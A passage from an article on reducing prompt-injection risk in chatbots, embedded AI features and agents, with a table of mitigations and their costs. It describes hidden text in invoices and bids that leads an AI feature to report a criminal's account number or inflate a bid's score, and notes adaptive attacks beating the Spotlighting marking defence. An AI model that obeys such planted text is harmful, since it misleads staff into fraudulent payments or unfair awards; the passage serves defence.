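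Besides the classifier and filters that EchoLeak got past, Microsoft's researchers have developed Spotlighting, a way of marking untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues found that a benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded against it as little as 1% of the time, but that the success rate rose above 95% when they adapted the attacks.

Marking is still worth using, because it takes little effort and stops crude attacks. But limiting which files Copilot can open protects a company more dependably.

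### When to do without the model

David C advises organisations to be suspicious of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection, and to consider not using an LLM where they can't tolerate the remaining risk.

His test of what an attacker could do with direct access to the tools helps identify such cases. An agent that pays invoices without approval, using the account numbers on them, fails this test at a firm that couldn't survive losing £50,000. The firm could still use a model to prepare the payments, while ordinary code restricted them to accounts already in the supplier record and an employee handled changes to that record. It would lose automation mainly for new suppliers and changes of bank, where it most needs to watch for fraud anyway.

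Logs can help with the remaining risk. David C recommends recording enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output and its use of tools. After an attack, the firm could search for the same hostile text in other tasks. The logs would contain confidential data, so the firm would need to protect them.

### When an employee enters the result herself

Restricting an AI feature's tools does not stop an employee from typing its false answer into another system. *APEX* explicitly excludes a similar case, in which the user authorises a reply to an email and the attacker controls only what the reply says. A check on actions would not block that reply, because sending it is permitted.

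The employee can instead check the most important fields against the original document. For an invoice, these are the supplier's name, the amount and the account number, which take perhaps a minute to compare. She should look at the invoice as it appears on the page, because text extracted by software may include the hidden line. This check would catch the £18,400 attack, in which the visible account number was correct. If the criminal had also changed the visible number, she would need to compare it with the supplier record and call the supplier on a number the company already had.

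Checking a long bid takes more time, but the council official doesn't have to read every bid in full. Before awarding the contract, she could look up the claims that earned the winning bid its points. A cheating bidder wants to win, so this check covers the summary that he has most reason to manipulate. The check works best if the AI feature reads each bid separately. Otherwise, one bidder's hidden text could also lower a rival's score, and nobody would check the rival's bid because it didn't win.

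The procurement system should also record which values came from an AI feature and link each one to its source document. This makes decisions based on a false entry much easier to find later, though it doesn't prevent the false entry.

| Deployment | Make an injection less likely to work | Limit what it can do | Catch it | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chatbot** | A trained model; removing the customer's message before the reply | No secrets in the prompt; access only to the customer's own records; no pictures from unapproved addresses | Logs; staff approval for refunds and special offers | Unusual questions go unanswered, and special offers take longer |
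| **Embedded feature** | Marking and detection; keeping out external mail where possible | Fewer file permissions; blocked outbound traffic; a separate model call and fixed form for each document | Links from each answer to its source | Answers miss excluded material, and forms lose detail |
| **Agent** | A trained model; specific instructions | Few tools; spending limits; a fixed plan with policies in code | Approval of consequential actions, showing the actual values; logs of tool use | Fewer completed tasks (86.6% → 73.2% for GPT-5.5 in one test of CaMeL) and more interruptions |
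| **Results entered by a person** | The safeguards for the feature that produced the result | Payments only to recorded accounts; a separate process for changing them | Key fields verified against the visible original; a call to the supplier about new bank details; a record of which values came from AI | About a minute for an invoice, but much of the time saved on a long document |
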